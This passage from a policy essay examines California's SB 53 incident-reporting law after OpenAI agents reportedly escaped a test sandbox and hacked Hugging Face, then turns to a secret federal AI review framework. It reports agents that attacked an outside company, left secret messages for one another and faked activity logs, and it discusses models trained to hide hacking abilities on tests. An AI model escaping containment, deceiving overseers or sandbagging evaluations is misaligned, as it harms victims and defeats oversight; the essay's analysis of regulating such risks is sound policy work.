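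Commentators disagree about the second element. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside the closed environment, not to see whether the models would escape and attack a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since the law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior".

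The third element is the hardest to satisfy. The attack did little financial damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities arguably increases catastrophic risk somewhat. But a model that breaks out of its developer's systems and hacks an outside party is close to the loss of control that the law's supporters feared.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, outside investigators found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings are much stronger evidence of deception than anyone had in July, but they don't settle the third element.

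The definition is flawed because a company has to know whether its model was deceptive, and how dangerous that was, before it knows whether to file a report. The facts that might have made this report compulsory came from an investigation that OpenAI could have refused to allow. Arnold and Llerena therefore argue that deception and loss of control should be enough to trigger a report, but that a report should not depend on proving either.

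The European rules are easier to apply. The Code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and gives companies five days to make a first report after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was required to notify them, because a careful company might do so just in case.

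### How the public found out

Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part five days later, then let a few outside researchers investigate, including METR, whose reviews of Anthropic are described in the previous section.

Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed to study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore gives much more information about the agents' behaviour than about OpenAI's.

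Lowering California's reporting threshold would not by itself have made any of this public. OpenAI would have sent Cal OES a short description, exempt from the public records law, and Cal OES would have included the attack in an anonymous total in 2027. The public did not learn of the attack from the notification to Brussels either. SB 53 also does not require the developer to warn the victim, who in this case was the only outsider who could have stopped the attack.

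In September, Reuters reported that autonomous agents linked to OpenAI had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar incidents there have been. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped, and that other developers might have had escapes they did not disclose. Meta disclosed incidents soon afterwards.

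### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer protection statute. The reported claims do not include a breach of SB 53, which is understandable because a state official had already testified that the attack was not reportable.

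California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). Four hundred such violations would equal the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But the state is suing under an older law that lets a court count each person a company misled as a separate violation, so the total could be much larger. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

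The case will also test how well the state can get documents from an unwilling company. Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations and says its lack of transparency has left the full extent of its violations unknown (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has yet decided who is right. If Bonta is, subpoenas are a slower way to get documents than a rule requiring companies to file them automatically.

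### The case for a narrow law

SB 53 is the less strict of two bills by state senator Scott Wiener. The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of the largest developers and a way to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody can verify this now, but an auditor might at least have asked how well OpenAI had isolated its tests.

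*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 too, and that companies would not have to report a hack that caused no harm. The gap was therefore known almost a year before the attack.

A better argument for SB 53 than the industry's convenience is that making companies disclose what they know gives legislators better information for the next law. Legislators know little about the risks of AI, and a detailed rule written today may be useless in a year, but they may act too late if they wait until they understand the risks. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) defended SB 53 on these grounds. The idea goes back to the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, who called their approach "trust but verify".

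A narrow reporting rule also saves the agency time. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Reports of failed logins could overwhelm Cal OES. But a report with four short items takes very little time to write or read, so it makes sense to require many of them and reserve detailed reports for serious cases, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

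Starting with disclosure is justified because it produces evidence, so the law should be judged by whether it does. SB 53 fell short in July, when one of the year's most informative incidents produced no compulsory report. The law's provisions for verification are also weak. The state can review incident reports, go to court and listen to whistleblowers, but the law does not require anyone to check whether a company follows its framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

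*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the approach but calls SB 53 a first step. Ziosi and twelve co-authors wrote the report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can automate AI research. It also treats basic questions as unsettled, such as how detailed a framework has to be. The contributors know the law well but are not outsiders. The lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the California report. One contributor now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

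### Proposed changes

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first major AI company to request changes to the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

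This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. KQED describes a second OpenAI incident, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The definition would probably not cover that incident, because the model apparently took nobody's confidential information. A regulator would still want to hear about the escape, because it was a useful warning. In addition, OpenAI asked only for a duty to monitor, not a duty to report.

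GovAI makes seven recommendations that go much further. The table sets them beside California's current rules.

| GovAI's recommendation | What SB 53 requires now |
|---|---|
| Report near misses | Only for some kinds of deceptive behaviour by a model, since the other categories require harm |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Internal use counts, but an evaluation designed to elicit the deception does not |
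| Investigate serious incidents and near misses independently | No investigation |
| Make it easier to trace an AI agent to its developer | Nothing |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | The unredacted text of published documents, for five years |
| Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly | Reports are confidential, but the company gets no protection from penalties |
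| Make developers fix the failures, check that they have, and share the lessons | An anonymous annual summary, which goes to the governor and the legislature |

Of these, preserving data may bring the most benefit for the least money. The investigators could describe the agents' secret messages only because OpenAI still had them. SB 53 would make a developer keep a redacted paragraph from its framework for five years, but has no similar rule for records that show how a model escaped.

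Legal protection for companies is harder to design well. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because they can usually avoid a penalty, but a company that expects the same leniency might take more risks with its tests. GovAI sensibly recommends only a trial of such protection.

Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes in September. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked for independent verification of frameworks and a wider duty to report incidents in which developers lose control of a model. He had already signed two bills that prepare for such verification. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), one sets up a system of independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors.

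Under the agencies' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, licensed verifiers would get enough access to test developers' models against state standards and would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators would then no longer have to suspect a violation before learning what a company had left out of its public documents. They would still depend on the verifier to find and report it, because the right to see the verifier's findings would not include the company's own text.

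The recommendations also address some of the ways a verifier might be too lenient with a developer. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of a verifier that was not independent or competent enough, and should consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. In an emergency, the state could order a developer to shut down a dangerous model immediately, subject to court review.

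None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

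## When the government's own review criteria are secret

In 2026 the US government began reviewing new AI models under a framework it has kept secret. Most of the regulators described so far publish their criteria, even when the documents they judge are confidential. The NRC, for example, lets reactor companies withhold parts of their reports but publishes the standards it applies to those reports. California's and Europe's AI rules are also public, although they let developers remove parts of documents before publishing them.

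### Secret submissions and secret standards

Most of the usual reasons for keeping a company's submission secret don't apply to the standard used to review it. Officials write the standard, so it should contain few trade secrets, and they don't have to admit their own mistakes in it. Only the security argument clearly applies to the standard too.

Secret criteria also cause problems that secret submissions do not. Suppose two frozen-pea factories ask to store more ammonia, and a regulator with unpublished criteria approves one and refuses the other. The refused factory doesn't know what to fix, so it may buy new gas detectors when the regulator was worried about its valves. People living near the approved factory can't tell how strict the criteria were. If the refused factory suspects favouritism, it can't prove its case, because it would have to compare both factories against criteria it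 has never seen. If the criteria were published and only the submissions were secret, a judge could read both files in private and compare them with the criteria.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The process was to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify.

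The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

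The order classifies only the testing process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

Events later in June gave developers a reason not to decline. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework. The department relied on export-control powers it had never used on an AI model. It lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI, meanwhile, agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. The companies' models may have posed different dangers, but without published criteria,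 outsiders could not check whether that explained the different treatment.

### Briefing selected companies

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies, including those three, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The officials told the companies that the White House would not publish the framework, though Semafor reported that officials also planned a public event to promote it.

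Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. If this account is right, even a company that has read the framework may not know whether its model is covered.

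Critics argue that the secrecy favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. However, the framework exempts open models, and Axios' sources expected it not to cover many companies with less advanced systems either. The disadvantage is greatest for a closed-model developer near the frontier that was not invited to the preview, because it may have to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing what that involves.

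The public doesn't learn much about the results either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish them or say who took part. Sam Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has stopped publishing assessments of models, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

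### The records lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for the text, the names of the participants, the terms and the legal basis, but not the classified tests or thresholds. It sued the agencies on 1 September.

Protect Democracy's lawyers argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. Their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) added that Californian legislators were about to vote on AI standards without knowing the federal standards.

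In September the White House science office released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of the text redacted and learned little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to the narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that the government had to provide:

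| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber-security information, and the privileges for internal deliberation, legal advice and presidential communications |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | The same privileges |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same cyber-security law, and confidential commercial information |

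The government said the names of the partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. The need to keep companies' submissions secret may well justify withholding the names, but not the criteria for choosing the partners.

The reasons for withholding the framework are harder to assess. The national security exemption applies only to classified information, yet in August a White House official had defended the secrecy by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official may have been wrong that the framework was unclassified, or the government may have classified some or all of it later.

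In NLRB v. Sears, a 1975 labour case, the Supreme Court held that the privilege for internal deliberation does not let an agency hide its "working law", the rules it actually applies. Protect Democracy can argue that a finished framework is working law if officials use it to review models. The government can reply that a voluntary framework isn't law, and presidential communications may be privileged even in final form. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November.

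Congress may get the framework before the public does. Democrats won both houses in November's elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and the administration's links with the industry. From January, their committees could subpoena the framework.

### The arguments about secrecy

The White House has given few reasons in public. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports its position that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. A stronger version of this argument is that hacking tests become less useful once developers know them:

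1. A test of a model's ability works only if nobody has prepared the model for those particular tasks.
2. A developer that knows the tasks can train the model to do badly on them, which may keep it below the threshold for review.
3. The model may still be able to do similar tasks that were not in the test.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test, whose procedure was public, and to pollute less while it lasted. The Environmental Protection Agency then told carmakers that it would add further tests, without saying what they would be, but it kept the emissions limits public. The risk of such cheating is a reason to keep the test tasks secret, but it gives no reason to hide the deadline for a review or who makes the decision.

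A Semafor columnist offers a different defence. He thinks there may be little to hide yet, because companies know more about AI safety than the government does, and the review mainly gives officials a head start on hacking abilities that they would want to keep private anyway. He may be right, but while the standard is secret, the public can't find out whether the government has a demanding test or hardly any test.

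The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. This is a strong argument for releasing the framework's legal basis, which should reveal nothing about how to attack a computer.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The order formally rules out a licence, and a developer can decline the review. But the government had just shown that it could take a company's models off the market at 90 minutes' notice, so a developer that declined would be taking a risk it couldn't measure. Thierer's description may therefore turn out to be accurate in practice.

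### Public thresholds and secret tests

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) makes the most developed proposal for dividing the standard into public and classified parts. She accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some of its methods classified. She wants it to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the maximum length of a review, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, a route of appeal, and annual figures on how many models it reviewed and with what results. If a review exceeded the maximum length, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

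De Mooy uses export control as a model. For decades the US government has published technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, so that companies know which products they need permission to export. It has kept its methods for assessing those products classified.

A secret threshold for chip exports would be worse than a published one, because exporters could not know which chips to hold back. But publishing the number lets companies design products to stay just below it. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of one such chip that exchanged data at 400. The department rewrote the thresholds a year later.

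A threshold for AI is harder to write. A chipmaker knows how fast its chip will be before making it, but a developer may not discover how well a model can hack until after training. California's law bases its threshold on the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to know in advance. De Mooy warns that this is only a rough guide, because a little extra training can add dangerous abilities without crossing the threshold. She would therefore use a public number to decide which models officials look at and secret tests to judge how dangerous they are. Setting the number low would delay some harmless models but let fewer dangerous ones through untested.

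Export controls also show that a public threshold does not guarantee fair decisions. Companies can learn from the rules when they need a licence, but the government doesn't normally publish which licences it grants. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, and that a congressional committee released the records only in November. If the AI framework copied export controls, companies would know when to expect a review, but outsiders couldn't check whether two companies with similar models got the same decision. De Mooy's annual figures would help a little, and written reasons for each decision would help more.

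A closer comparison for the secret part is the route of a driving test. In Britain, learners can find out which skills the examiner will assess and how many faults they can make before they fail, but not which route they will drive. The testing agency stopped publishing its routes in 2010 so that learners would not practise only those roads.

The comparison has one important weakness, which is that a developer could use a published list of dangerous abilities to teach its model to hide them, while a learner who studies the published skills becomes a better driver. Reviewers would need to look for hidden abilities, for example by retraining a copy of the model to perform as well as it can. Knowing how the developer trained the model would also help.

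### What the government could publish

The table applies this division to the parts of a review standard.

| Part of the standard | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of ability that trigger a review, such as breaking into a network without human help | Yes | Developers need to plan, and attackers already know that these abilities are useful |
| Computing threshold for a first check | Yes | Some companies will try to stay below it, so officials must update it |
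| Time limit, possible outcomes and right of appeal | Yes | They reveal nothing about the tests |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Yes | Companies left out can see why and object |
| Names of trusted partners | Sometimes | Hackers may target organisations that have early access |
| Test tasks, and the exact score that counts as dangerous | No, until officials retire the test | Developers could train for them, and foreign governments could learn what the NSA can detect |
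| Date and outcome of each review | Yes | Outsiders can compare how companies fare |
| Software flaws found during a review | Not until someone has fixed them | Attackers could use them |

The leaked parts of the framework mostly cover definitions and procedure, which belong in the rows marked "yes". Seven pages also leave little room for test tasks. The government could therefore very likely release some of the text, although it might reasonably keep the rules for storing unreleased models secret.

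A compulsory review could be more open than the voluntary one. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to let the NSA examine each covered model and explain how it had trained the model. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. The Commerce Department would have to write regulations, which federal agencies normally publish in draft for comment, so the public could read at least the procedure. The bill had only reached committee when MeriTalk described it.

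The administration has already published some terms for another voluntary scheme, the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed, for example, to hire external auditors by the end of the year, so anyone can ask them in January whether they have.

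Someone outside the NSA would still need to read the test tasks, since closed review depends on independent and competent reviewers. An inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee could have experts with security clearance read the tasks and report whether they are demanding. Officials could also publish how a few older, well-known models scored. Researchers who had studied those models could then estimate how hard the test was without seeing the tasks.
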